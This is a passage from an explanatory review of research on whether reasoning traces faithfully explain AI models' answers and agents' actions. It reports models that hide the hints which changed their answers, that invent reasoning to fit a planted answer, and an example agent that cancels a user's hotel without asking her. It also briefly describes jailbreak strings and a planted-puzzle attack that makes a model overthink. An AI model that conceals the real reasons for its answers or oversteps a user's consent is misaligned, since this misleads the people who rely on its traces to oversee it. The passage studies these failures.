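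Kambhampati and colleagues also criticise the "aha moment" that DeepSeek reported in its R1 model, which wrote "aha" partway through a problem as if it had suddenly understood something. When a person says "aha", something has already changed in their mind. They argue that the model has no lasting internal state that could change in this way, and that its next pass differs from the last only because the text includes one more token. This argument is not enough to dismiss all such passages, because in the experiments by Boppana and colleagues described earlier, sudden realisations in the text tended to appear in responses where the model's expected answer shifted.

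Their main evidence comes from Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, who chose a task in which a program could check every step of the trace. They trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a grid of 30 by 30 cells. The training examples included traces from A*, a standard search method. A* repeatedly explores the cell n with the lowest value of

f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

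where g(n) is the number of steps from the start and h(n) is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal. Each line of the trace records that the search has added a cell to its list or finished with it, along with these two numbers.

They then trained other models on the same mazes and the same correct solutions, but with the traces swapped around, so that each maze came with the search record of a different one. If the models needed the content of the traces, this should have ruined their performance. In most of the tests it improved it:

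| Mazes used in training | Mazes used in the test | Solved after training on correct traces | Solved after training on swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | Same type | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Without loops | Cave-like, with loops | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Random walls | Same type | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| Random walls | Cave-like, with loops | 62.1% | 95.4% |

A model trained on the loop-free mazes without traces solved only 10% of them, so writing a trace helped a lot even when it described the wrong maze. None of the correct solutions from models trained on swapped traces followed a valid trace. When Valmeekam and colleagues mixed correct and swapped traces in the training data, performance fell and then recovered as the share of swapped traces grew. They suggest that consistency matters more than correctness.

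They also found that models trained on correct traces sometimes reached the right solution after an invalid one. For the loop-free mazes, 97.7% of correct solutions followed a fully valid trace, but only 51.8% did in a separate test on problems harder than any in the training data. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a single wrong line invalidates the whole trace. A trace of 500 lines, each with a 99.9% chance of being right, would be invalid about 39% of the time. Further reinforcement learning had a more troubling effect. For the model trained on mazes with random walls, it raised the share of solved mazes from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of correct solutions with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The other model showed no such decline.

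The record of a different maze might help because the model works out the answer inside its layers, and writing anything at all gives it more computation to do so. Jacob Pfau and colleagues trained models that could solve certain problems only if they first wrote a row of dots. *State over Tokens* (2025) offers another possibility, that the tokens carry the model's progress from one pass to the next in a code that has little to do with their meaning in English.

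Kambhampati and colleagues suggest thinking of the trace as an addition to the prompt, which the model learns to write because it makes a correct answer more likely. They compare it to the strings of apparent gibberish that attackers have used to override a model's safety training. Those strings show that text can strongly affect a model without being readable.

The maze experiment shows that a trace can be useful without meaning what it appears to mean, but it doesn't show that this is true of the traces people actually read. The models had never seen English, and their training rewarded them for copying irrelevant records. Valmeekam and colleagues got largely similar results when they further trained an existing language model, Qwen3 8B, on the mazes, but this too shows what a model can learn to do when someone gives it swapped traces. Neither experiment measures how often a model trained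 on human writing would drift away from the ordinary meaning of its words. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that intermediate tokens may have a meaning that people can interpret, but need not have one.

Their advice is to check the answer and ignore the trace. This works well for a path through a maze or a program that comes with tests. It works less well where nobody can readily confirm the answer, as with many medical questions. Checking an answer also never reveals the reason for it. The traveller in Lyon could confirm that Hotel B is near the station and costs less than €120 without finding out that the booking assistant had instructions to favour it.

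### The hint experiment

For ordinary language, where no program can check each step, researchers usually test faithfulness with planted hints, like the professor's opinion in the earlier chemistry example. A typical experiment goes as follows:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question, and the researchers record its choice.
2. They pick one of the other options and add a hint in its favour, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor thinks it is correct.
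3. The model answers again. The researchers keep only the questions on which it switches to the hinted option.
4. A second model, acting as judge, reads each of the new traces and decides whether it acknowledges the hint's influence.

The result is an acknowledgment rate:

traces that acknowledge the hint / answers that switched to the hinted option.

Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava criticise this test in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, but they began by reproducing it. When they told Google's small Gemma 3 4B model about the professor's opinion, it switched to the hinted option on 1,427 of 2,376 school science questions. According to the judge, 246 of those 1,427 traces (17%) acknowledged the professor.

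Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. In one version, they showed GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 a few example questions in which the correct answer was always in the same position, such as option B. The models picked up the pattern and often chose that position on new questions, even when it was wrong. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and in their traces the models argued for the wrong answers without mentioning the pattern. These models wrote traces because they were prompted to, so it was reasonable to hope that models trained to reason would do better.

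In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged a hint that had changed its answer about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. The traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that acknowledged it, so lack of space does not explain the omissions.

These rates depend heavily on how the test is done. James Chua and Owain Evans found a rate of 59% for the same model, DeepSeek-R1, and 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which had not had the same reasoning training. In a study of 445 logic puzzles, Cornish and Rogers found that R1 reported harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A model can therefore behave very differently with different kinds of influence, and a single rate may not show this.

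Newer models vary widely in how often they acknowledge a hint that changed their answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight models 498 questions with the same six kinds of hint that Chen and colleagues used, and found 10,276 cases in which the hint changed the answer. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint least often, in 39.7% of its cases, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale most often, in 89.9%. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. Across all the models, the rate was only 53.9% for hints that appealed to the user's opinion and 35.5% for hints that invited the model to be consistent with an earlier answer.

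The figure for DeepSeek's newer model is much higher than the one Chen and colleagues reported for R1, but the two studies judged traces differently, so the gap may overstate the improvement. Young found that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints based on the user's opinion, agreement between two of the methods was as low as 0.06, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Outsiders also cannot run this test on most leading commercial models, because they never see the raw traces.

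Young's keyword search found signs that the model acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of answers. Young takes this to mean that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in the answer. The search cannot establish that, because an answer is usually much shorter than a trace, and a trace may mention a hint only to reject it. Still, a user of a product that hides the trace would usually not have learned about the hint.

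### Is leaving out the hint unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava object that the hint test treats an incomplete trace as an unfaithful one. Any account in ordinary language has to compress a calculation spread across many parts of the model, so it will leave out some of what mattered. A trace can omit the professor's hint and still describe other reasons that helped produce the answer. In their view, the hint test shows whether a trace mentions one influence, and researchers need other tests to find out whether the reasons it does give helped produce the answer.

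They began with the traces that had failed the hint test. In one check, they replaced the whole trace with three dots. If the answer changed, the trace had been contributing to it. Up to 72% of Qwen3 32B's traces passed this check for one type of hint, while none passed for some other models and hints. In another check, they trained the model to forget individual steps and looked for a change in its answer. For one small Llama model, at least half of the traces they could test contained a step that affected the answer. Many traces that leave out the hint therefore do affect the answer, but a trace with no meaning for the reader could also pass these checks, as the maze experiment shows.

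Their next argument is that a trace may leave out the hint by chance, in which case the model should mention it in some other attempt. To measure this, they sampled 128 responses to each question. Let n be the number that switched to the hinted answer, and c the number of those whose traces acknowledged the hint. Then

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. The fraction is the chance that a random set of k responses contains no acknowledgment, so faithful@k is the chance that at least one of them does. They average this over the questions.

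With the professor hint, Gemma 3 4B's score rose to about 0.9 at k = 16, while the two small Llama models stayed below 0.5. All three models' scores barely rose with the metadata hint, which gave the answer in a line of computer code attached to the question, or with the hint that marked the correct options with black squares. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that a trace that leaves out the professor is often just incomplete, while leaving out the other hints looks more like unfaithfulness.

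The score can reach 0.9 even when far fewer than 90% of traces acknowledge the hint. If 10 out of 100 responses do so, faithful@1 is 0.10 but faithful@16 is 0.84. Zaman and Srivastava recognise that the score could reflect a few lucky traces, and reply that luck would make it grow similarly for every type of hint. But the growth depends on how common acknowledgment is. In the original test, Gemma acknowledged the professor in 17% of cases and the metadata in 0.4%. If each new attempt had the same odds, the scores at k = 16 would be about 0.95 and 0.07, so chance alone would produce one steep curve and one nearly flat one. For a patient or traveller who sees one trace, the relevant figure is still 17%.

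The judge's accuracy is also in doubt. Zaman and Srivastava compared it with human readers on 100 traces and reported that only 36% of the acknowledgments it found were correct, and that it found only 31% of those the readers had identified. That works out to 5 traces that both counted, 9 that only the judge counted and 11 that only the readers counted. The results of their other checks held up when they used only traces with no words from the hint, but that precaution does not help faithful@k, because the judge's false alarms accumulate over repeated attempts.

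Their last experiment gives the best support for their view. It separates two ways in which a hint can change an answer: directly, or by changing the trace, which then changes the answer. Let p be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer. The two effects are

direct effect = p(question with hint, original trace) − p(question without hint, original trace)

indirect effect = p(question without hint, new trace) − p(question without hint, original trace),

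where the new trace is the one the model wrote after seeing the hint. Suppose p is 10% to begin with. It rises to 40% if the researchers add the hint but keep the original trace, and to 35% if they remove the hint but insert the new trace. The direct effect is then 30 percentage points and the indirect effect 25.

Zaman and Srivastava took traces that did not mention the professor and added them to the original question, without the hint. The traces still made the hinted answer more likely for all three small models on all three sets of questions. This is a positive indirect effect. The hint therefore worked partly through the traces, which the models had not simply added to a decision they had already made. The direct effect was usually larger with the metadata hint, and the indirect effect was usually larger with the black squares hint. With the metadata hint, however, Qwen3 32B's traces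 made the hinted answer less likely.

This result counters the claim that traces have no effect on the answer, but it does less to show that they are good explanations. Zaman and Srivastava's examples include traces that reached the hinted answer by stating something false. In another example, the model treated an electrical path as a physical path that had to be free of obstacles. These arguments may well have affected the answers, but a reader would still think the model had chosen the option because of the argument, when the hint had led it to construct that argument.

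### What remains in dispute

Barez and colleagues respond to Zaman and Srivastava in a single sentence, accepting that hint tests may overstate unfaithfulness but calling any notable amount of it dangerous. This is a fair warning to a hospital that would act on a single trace. But it doesn't answer the objection, which is about what the tests measure, and it treats a model that conceals three out of four hints much like one that conceals one in ten.

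Elsewhere in their paper, Barez and colleagues come closer to Zaman and Srivastava's distinction between an incomplete trace and an unfaithful one. They describe a trace that leaves out a mental shortcut as "lossy, not false", and still useful if researchers have validated it. They call a trace that argues for a planted answer actively misleading. The remaining disagreement is partly about definitions, because Barez and colleagues make completeness a condition of faithfulness, while Zaman and Srivastava treat it as a separate quality.

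Some traces leave out the hint but give other reasons that did contribute to the answer, while others contain invented reasons. In a case Barez and colleagues take from Lindsey and colleagues, a model received a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. Its trace showed a calculation that arrived at 4, but its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the hint and made up an intermediate value of 0.8 to fit. Adding a sentence about the hint would complete the first kind of trace, but this calculation would still be invented. The hint test counts both kinds as the same failure, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 25% acknowledgment rate doesn't show how many of the remaining 75% were merely incomplete.

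Both sides recommend using several tests together, including tests of the model's internals. The tests also need to cover harder problems, because most of the hint experiments use multiple-choice questions, many of which a model could answer without writing out any reasoning. Even defenders of the trace would expect it to be least reliable on such questions.

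## The case for shorter reasoning

Engineers argue for shorter traces to save computing resources, and their argument doesn't depend on whether a trace explains an answer. Every token costs money and uses time and electricity. Much of the text is repetitive, and models often answer about as well with far less of it. On this view, extra tokens are justified only if they improve the answer. *Efficient Inference for Large Reasoning Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of ways to shorten traces, describes the goal as using fewer thinking tokens while preserving the quality of the reasoning. In most experiments, "quality" means the share of final answers that are correct.

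### What a trace costs

Developers charge for the tokens in a trace at the same rate as for those in the answer, so

cost = (trace tokens + answer tokens) × price per output token.

Claude Opus 5.5 launched in September 2026 at $20 per million output tokens (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*). At that price, a 4,000-token trace and a 300-token answer together cost $0.086. Shortening the trace to 1,000 tokens reduces the total to $0.026. GPT-6 Astra costs $50 per million, according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5.5 with Fable 5.1 level performance*, so the same answer would cost $0.215 with the longer trace and $0.065 with the shorter one.

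The difference in cost is too small to notice on one question, but a company that answers a million questions a month with Opus 5.5 would pay $86,000 with the longer traces and $26,000 with the shorter ones. An agent that reasons at the longer length before each of 50 actions would cost $4.30 in output per task.

Longer traces also take longer to generate, because each token requires another pass through the model. In *TokenSkip*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2025) timed a small Llama model on one graphics card. It took 6.0 seconds on problems where its traces averaged 213 tokens and 16.4 seconds where they averaged 503. At that speed, a 4,000-token trace would take about two minutes. Commercial services are much faster, but longer traces still make their users wait longer. Each pass also uses electricity, although researchers usually report tokens or seconds rather than energy.

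Developers now advertise brevity as a feature. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model costs 40% less to run than its predecessor, Opus 5, partly because of lower prices and partly because it uses fewer tokens. In one customer's test, Opus 5 needed 2.5 times as many tokens as Opus 5.5 to audit and fix the same software, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). Those tokens include code and messages as well as traces, and the two models differ in other ways, so a comparison within one model is more useful here. Another customer, an executive at Deloitte Consulting, reported without published data that Opus 5.5 at low effort matched its higher settings on one kind of business analysis with half the output.

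### Why engineers think much of the text is unnecessary

Traces tend to get longer during reinforcement learning. The Kimi Team's *Kimi k1.5* (2025), a report on a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, describes how responses became much longer during training. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) calls this "length inflation". It happens because a model loses no reward by repeatedly rechecking its work if the reward depends only on the answer.

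Longer reasoning can improve accuracy. In *ConMax*, Hu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model to imitate the long traces of a DeepSeek reasoning model. Its average accuracy on five tests rose from 45.1% to 54.2%, while its responses grew from 765 tokens to 8,603. Engineers accept that the model needed some of the additional tokens to achieve this gain, but doubt that it needed all of them.

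*ThinkPrune* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model used 453 tokens just to understand the problem, and 166 after it was trained to be brief. Long reasoning can also accompany worse results. Liu and colleagues cite research in which software agents that overthought resolved fewer of the faults they worked on. They also describe an attack that exploits overthinking by planting a harmless but laborious puzzle, such as a Sudoku, in a document the model will consult. The model then runs up a large bill working on it.

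### Asking for brevity and enforcing a limit

The easiest way to get shorter reasoning is to ask the model for it. Xia and colleagues told Llama 3.1 8B to use 50% fewer words in its reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the model cut only 11% of the tokens, and its accuracy fell from 86.2% to 83.7%. When they asked for a 10% reduction, its traces got slightly longer.

Larger models follow such requests better, particularly with examples. A technique called Chain of Draft asks for only the essential steps. Liu and colleagues report that, with a few worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o used this technique to solve 91.1% of the GSM8K problems with an average of 44 tokens. Without the examples, it solved 84.4% using 76 tokens.

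A developer can instead stop the model at a fixed number of tokens, which guarantees shorter output but can ruin the answer. When Xia and colleagues cut the Llama model's output to about half its usual length, accuracy on GSM8K fell to 7%, probably because most responses ended before the model had given an answer. A gentler version, called budget forcing, inserts a marker that ends the reasoning and makes the model answer at once, but the model still doesn't plan for the limit. In the example from Hou and colleagues, the model used up its 2,000-token budget before it found its mistake, and it answered wrongly.

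In *L1*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) object that stopping a model's reasoning suddenly often cuts it off mid-step, which harms both accuracy and "user interpretability". A reader would see an answer that doesn't follow from the last thing the model wrote.

### Training on shortened traces

A model can learn to write briefly by imitating brief examples. The Kimi team collected these examples by sampling eight responses to each question and keeping the shortest correct one. Other researchers edit the traces to make them shorter.

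Xia and colleagues delete individual tokens. Their method, TokenSkip, works as follows:

1. The model writes traces for a set of training problems, and the researchers discard those that lead to wrong answers.
2. A smaller model, which learned from GPT-4's judgments of which words are important, scores every token in the remaining traces.
3. The researchers choose a share to keep, between 50% and 100%, and delete the lowest-scoring tokens.
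4. They train the original model on the shortened traces, with the chosen share written after each question. A user can later request a particular level of compression.

Numbers and equations tend to score highly, while words such as "so" and "since" score low. A trace about people's ages shrinks to fragments like "Deanna 26 Marcus five younger". On GSM8K, Qwen2.5 14B's average trace fell from 313 tokens to 181, and the model lost less than 0.4 percentage points of accuracy. The smaller Llama model's accuracy fell more, from 86.2% to 78.2%, when its traces were about half their usual length, but this was still far better than its 7% accuracy with a fixed limit.

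ConMax keeps whole sentences. Hu and colleagues trained one model to rewrite another's traces, and scored each rewritten trace with

reward = C(answer) + β · C(trace).

Here C(answer) is the average log-probability that a fixed reasoning model gives to the tokens of the correct answer after reading the shortened trace. C(trace) is the average log-probability it gives to the tokens of the shortened trace, and β sets the balance between the two. The first term rewards traces that still lead to the answer, and the second discourages strings of disconnected keywords, because the fixed model would give them low probability. The reward contains no length penalty because the rewriting model is already instructed to compress.

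Hu and colleagues then trained Qwen models of three sizes on the rewritten traces. The 7B model's responses were 43% shorter than those of the same model trained on full traces, and its accuracy was 0.7 points lower. They also gave the rewriting model its instructions without the special training, which produced much shorter traces, but a 7B model trained on them scored 38.1%, below the 45.1% it had scored with no training. Hu and colleagues explain that models asked to be concise often simplify the reasoning instead.

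### Rewarding shorter responses

Developers can also use the reward in reinforcement learning to shorten traces. Three widely used methods do this differently, so each gives the model a different incentive to leave something out.

*ThinkPrune* sets a hard limit of L tokens:

reward = 1 if the first L tokens contain a correct answer, otherwise 0.

A correct answer that comes after the token limit gets the same reward as a wrong one. The prompt includes this limit. In one version, Hou and colleagues lowered the limit in stages, from 4,000 tokens to 3,000 and then 2,000, so that the model could adjust.

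*L1* puts a target length in the prompt, such as "Think for 1,500 tokens." If n is the target, the reward in the first version, L1-Exact, is

reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) − 0.0003 × |n − length|.

During training, Aggarwal and Welleck picked targets at random between 100 and 4,000, so the model learned to work at many lengths. In a second version, L1-Max, the target is a ceiling:

reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) × clip(0.0003 × (n − length) + 0.5),

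where "clip" raises negative values to 0 and lowers values above 1 to 1.

The *Kimi k1.5* penalty compares several responses to the same problem. For each response, the team calculates

s = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest),

which runs from 0.5 for the shortest response to −0.5 for the longest. A correct response receives s, multiplied by a chosen weight, on top of its reward for the answer. A wrong response receives it only if s is negative, so a model never gains by being wrong quickly.

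Suppose a model gives three correct responses to a problem, of 500, 1,500 and 2,500 tokens. With a ThinkPrune limit of 2,000, an L1 target of 1,500 and a Kimi weight of 1, the rewards are:

| Method | 500 tokens | 1,500 tokens | 2,500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkPrune | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| L1-Exact | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| L1-Max | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Kimi k1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Only the differences within a row matter, because training favours the better-scoring responses to each problem. ThinkPrune rejects the longest response but does not reward 500 tokens over 1,500. L1-Exact trains the model to write more than it did in the shortest response. L1-Max and the Kimi penalty both favour the shortest response.

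The Kimi penalty also favors shorter responses however short they all become. Three correct responses of 500, 505 and 510 tokens would again receive 1.5, 1 and 0.5. Under ThinkPrune, the model can include a sentence like "I'm not certain" in the earlier medical example without losing reward, as long as the whole response stays within the limit, but under the Kimi penalty a few extra words can lower the reward even when the response is already brief.

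The methods also score wrong answers differently. If the 2,500-token response had been wrong, it would have scored 0 under ThinkPrune and L1-Max, −0.3 under L1-Exact and −0.5 under the Kimi penalty. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) attributes a rival method's higher accuracy than Kimi's to comparing lengths only among correct responses. Penalising long wrong answers may teach a model to stop reasoning early on problems it could have solved with more work.

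It is hard to choose the right strength for a length penalty. The Kimi team found that the penalty could slow the early stages of training, so they began without it. In *LEASH*, Li, Ma and colleagues argue that any fixed penalty is hard to tune because a model's abilities change as it learns, and they propose one that adapts. Companies have used length-based rewards in their own models, including HyperCLOVA X THINK, a Korean model trained first with L1-Exact and then with L1-Max, at budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens (*HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report*, 2025).

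### Reasoning without readable text

All of these methods leave some text to read, but latent reasoning keeps the intermediate steps in the model's internal numbers. Coconut, a method described in *Efficient Reasoning Models* (2025), feeds the numbers from the model's last layer back in as input instead of using them to choose a token. In the earlier common-divisor calculation, the remainder 147 might still exist in those numbers, but nobody could read it off and check it.

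A token carries little information. Choosing one from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most log₂ 100,000, or about 17 bits, while a layer's output contains hundreds or thousands of numbers. If a model passes on all those numbers instead of a single token, its output doesn't have to be reduced to one word at each step. *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) gives this as a reason to expect such models to explore a wider range of solutions and use fewer resources.

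Other researchers combine the two approaches. Some train a model to replace a written chain with a few special tokens that stand for compressed reasoning. Others convert only the first part of the trace and leave the rest in words.

Liu and colleagues conclude that latent reasoning can match or beat written reasoning with much less computation, but the GSM8K results they collected only weakly support this. Coconut, using GPT-2, a model from 2019, solved 34.1% of problems with only 8.2 tokens per problem. Another method reached 55.6% with a small Llama model. Both scores are well below the 78.2% that Xia and colleagues' Llama model achieved with half its trace removed, although that model is much larger. A fair test would apply latent reasoning and shortened written reasoning to the same strong model.

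### How much accuracy survives

The training methods have produced large savings on models with up to 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model:

| Method and model | Tokens before | Tokens after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenSkip, Llama 3.1 8B | 503 | 349 | 48.6% | 46.7% |
| ConMax, Qwen2.5 7B | 8,603 | 4,906 | 54.2% | 53.5% |
| ConMax, Qwen2.5 14B | 6,481 | 4,593 | 61.1% | 59.6% |
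| ThinkPrune, R1-Distill 1.5B | 10,355 | 3,574 | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| ThinkPrune, DeepScaleR 1.5B | 5,914 | 3,370 | 65.7% | 63.2% |
| ThinkPrune, QwQ 32B | 8,763 | 4,494 | 85.6% | 82.4% |

The TokenSkip figures come from MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The other figures are averages over four or five tests, mostly of mathematics. For ConMax, "before" means the same model trained on full traces.

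Most strikingly, R1-Distill used two-thirds fewer tokens after pruning and became slightly more accurate. But the extra training could have improved its accuracy enough to hide a loss from shorter traces. R1-Distill had learned by copying DeepSeek-R1's traces and had never had reinforcement learning, which tends to improve such models whether or not it shortens their traces. DeepScaleR, which is the same model after reinforcement learning, scored 65.7% before any pruning. DeepScaleR and QwQ, which had already had reinforcement learning, became less accurate after pruning.

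A small fall in accuracy can also mean many more errors. QwQ's average accuracy fell by only 3.2 points, but its share of wrong answers rose from 14.4% to 17.6%, an increase of more than a fifth. The losses were greatest on the AIME, the hardest test, where QwQ dropped from 78.8% to 72.5%. On MATH-500, it dropped from 95.1% to 93.8%. The short-trace version of Kimi k1.5 shows a similar pattern. It scored 60.8% on the AIME, compared with 77.5% for the long-trace version, and 94.6% on MATH-500, compared with 96.2%.

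Models can partly adapt to this. After training with a final limit of 2,000 tokens, R1-Distill averaged 1,938 tokens on MATH-500 but 5,631 on the AIME, where the test allowed it more tokens. Hou and colleagues cut QwQ's average on the AIME from about 14,000 tokens to 8,000 with little loss of accuracy, but accuracy fell sharply when they cut further.

Training a model to keep to a token budget works much better than enforcing the budget. With budgets of 512 and 1,024 tokens, Aggarwal and Welleck's models scored 20 to 25 points higher than models limited by budget forcing. One of their models, L1-Max, scored 46.2% on four mathematics tests with an average of 720 tokens, while a comparable model without reasoning training scored 41.0% with 752.

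The effect on larger models is less clear. Xia and colleagues found that larger models lost less accuracy when they skipped tokens. Hu and colleagues found the reverse with ConMax, where the 3B model improved by 2.7 points and the 14B model lost 1.5. They suggest that larger models can learn from fine details in the original traces that compression removes.

### What the evaluations leave out

These experiments score the final answer and count the tokens, and some also measure the delay. None of these measurements would show that a model had stopped stating its doubts if it still answered correctly, which is the earlier objection to naive truncation.

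Nearly all the methods in the survey by Liu and colleagues were tested on mathematics, often on nothing else, and only one was tested on medical questions. Liu and colleagues explain that problems with fixed answers make it easier to define what the training should reward. But the effects extend beyond mathematics. Lewis-Lim and colleagues applied ThinkPrune, L1 and the Kimi penalty to three models using only competition mathematics problems, and every method also shortened the models' traces on a broad test of general knowledge. A developer who checks a shortened model only on mathematics may therefore not notice changes in how it reasons about other subjects, such as medicine.

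To see what their training removed, Hou and colleagues counted certain phrases per 1,000 tokens in R1-Distill's responses to MATH-500. Phrases that signal hesitation or self-correction became much rarer, phrases about checking became slightly rarer, and phrases about calculation became a little more common. They also had GPT-4o divide the responses into phases. The pruned model spent a smaller share of its steps reassessing its solution and exploring alternatives, and a larger share applying theorems and computing.

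Hou and colleagues describe the steps that shrank as relatively redundant, which is reasonable for a mathematics problem whose answer is right. But for the patient with the cough, the doubt and the rejected alternatives were the most useful lines in the trace. These figures don't separate the loss of steps like those from the loss of repeated checks of the same sum.

### Whether shorter traces serve readers

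Researchers on efficiency sometimes consider the reader. The Kimi team observe that people often don't like overthinking. Hou and colleagues tested readability by measuring perplexity, which is how hard another model finds it to predict each token of the text. Pruning barely changed it (from 1.91 to 1.90 for R1-Distill). This is good evidence that the traces had not turned into gibberish or a mixture of languages, which can happen in reinforcement learning. But perplexity is little help in judging whether a person would understand the traces, since one that repeated the same sentence twenty times would also be easy to predict.

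Xia and colleagues go further and claim that a compressed trace stays interpretable because a model can restore the full version on request. In their example, Llama turns the fragments about Deanna and Marcus back into clear sentences. But the restored version also contains equations, such as M = D − 5, that were not in the original, because Llama wrote a new explanation based on the fragments. This works for a school problem, where the missing words can be worked out from the numbers, but it couldn't recover a doubt or an assumption that the compressed trace left out entirely.

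Liu and colleagues are more cautious, warning that compression may leave out essential steps and that latent reasoning is difficult to verify. They would keep written steps in medicine and law, where people need to hold someone accountable, and accept hidden reasoning in automated trading or robotics, where speed often matters more. They also call for experiments on how these methods affect people's trust as well as the models' accuracy.

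The best argument efficiency researchers can offer readers is that a shorter trace may be easier to follow. At roughly three-quarters of a word per token, a 4,000-token trace is about 3,000 words long. Most people would need more than ten minutes to read it, compared with about three for a 1,000-token trace. A doctor with only three minutes would not reach a doubt on the eighth page of a long trace. In an example from Hou and colleagues, the original model repeatedly goes back over a simple mathematics problem, while the pruned model solves it and checks it once. A student would learn more from the second version and be more likely to finish it. The earlier finding that people rated DeepSeek-R1's long traces the most demanding to follow also supports this argument.

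## Whether a trace explains what an agent does

Most of the evidence so far concerns models that answer questions. An agent also sends messages, spends money and changes files, and people read its trace to find out why. A reader can often check an answer before relying on it, but by the time anyone asks about an action, the agent may already have paid a deposit or deleted a file. Actions also depend on what the agent's tools returned, which the user may never have seen. A single action can also be hard to interpret without knowing the plan it belongs to. For example, an agent might open a hotel's booking conditions to prepare a cancellation, to claim a refund or to find out when breakfast starts.

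The sceptics' advice to check the result and ignore the trace is therefore harder to follow with agents.

### Thought, action and observation

Many agents work in a loop that Shunyu Yao and colleagues described in 2022 under the name ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting". The model writes a thought, such as "I need the train's arrival time", and then an action, which is a request to a tool. Software runs the tool and adds the result, called an observation, to the text. The model reads everything so far and writes its next thought, and the loop continues until the task is finished.

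The earlier formula for a question and its answer applies to each step of the loop, with all the text so far in place of the question. The result of each action is added to that text, so a mistake in one step can affect every later step.

Observations also stay in the text as the loop runs, which gives the agent a second form of working memory. An agent that has just looked up an arrival time can use it without repeating it in a thought. The argument that hard problems force a model to write out its reasoning is weaker for agents, because each step of a long task may be easy enough to choose without writing anything.

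Thoughts don't always lead to better actions. *StateAct* (2024) compares agents that only act with ReAct agents, which also write out thoughts, averaging over models from three families. Adding thoughts raised the score from 0.51 to 0.58 on simulated household tasks and from 0.19 to 0.26 on online shopping, but lowered it from 0.27 to 0.23 on a crafting game. For agents that also kept a written note of their current state, adding thoughts lowered the shopping score from 0.31 to 0.18. These results show that an agent can sometimes act as well or better without thoughts, but they are weak evidence of how much thoughts help today's agents, whose models have had far more training in using their traces.

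### What the log shows and what only the trace shows

The software that runs an agent's tools can log each request and its result. The model doesn't write this log, so the log can reliably show what happened even when the trace is misleading.

Suppose a traveller has a hotel booked in Lyon for tonight. Her meeting is running late, so she asks an agent to put her on a later train and sort out anything else that has to change. When she next looks at her phone, her hotel booking is gone.

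| Activity log | Trace |
|---|---|
| Changed the train ticket. New arrival time: 23:10. | This is the first train after her meeting. |
| Opened the hotel's conditions. Reception closes at 22:00. Free cancellation until 18:00 today. | She'll arrive after reception closes. |
| Cancelled the hotel at 17:52. No charge. | I'll assume nobody can let her in later. Free cancellation ends in eight minutes, so I won't wait to ask her. |
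| Booked another hotel for €15 more. | This one has a 24-hour reception. |

The traveller could probably guess from the log that her late arrival led to the cancellation. She can learn only from the trace that the agent assumed nobody could let her in, and that it decided not to ask her because of the deadline. If she knows that the hotel leaves keys in a box by the door, she can see which assumption was wrong and correct it next time.

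She also needs the log to check the trace. If the agent had written that cancellation was free when the hotel's conditions listed a €60 charge, she could catch the error by comparing the two. If it had written that it would ask for her consent, she could see in the log whether it ever sent the request.

Even together, the two records don't prove why the agent cancelled. It might have switched hotels anyway, perhaps because the travel agency had told it to favour a partner. To find out, someone would have to repeat the task with a reception that stays open all night and see whether the agent still cancels.

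### Do actions match the stated reasons?

Researchers can run this kind of comparison on driving models, because a planned path is easy to check against the trace written before it. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, studied models that take in camera images, write a short trace and then plan a path for the car. They give the example of a tree fallen across the lane. If a model writes that it is changing lanes because of the tree, and this is true, it should drive straight on when the tree isn't there.

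In their own model, the trace has three parts: a description of the scene, a justification for the next move, and a named manoeuvre such as "yield" or "turn right". The model then gives the path as a series of points. Foutter and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro judge whether five pairs fitted together:

- the scene and its description
- the description and the justification
- the justification and the manoeuvre
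- the manoeuvre and the path
- the justification and the path

Four people labelled 100 traces to check Gemini's judgments. Gemini agreed with the majority in 83 of 94 cases on each of the two pairs that involve the path.

They first trained the model on examples of expert driving with written reasons. They then compared several kinds of reward in reinforcement learning, using about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany:

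| Further training | Manoeuvre fits justification | Path fits manoeuvre | Path fits justification | All five pairs fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 60.1% | 43.2% | 27.7% |
| Reward for accurate paths | 95.5% | 73.6% | 59.1% | 43.4% |
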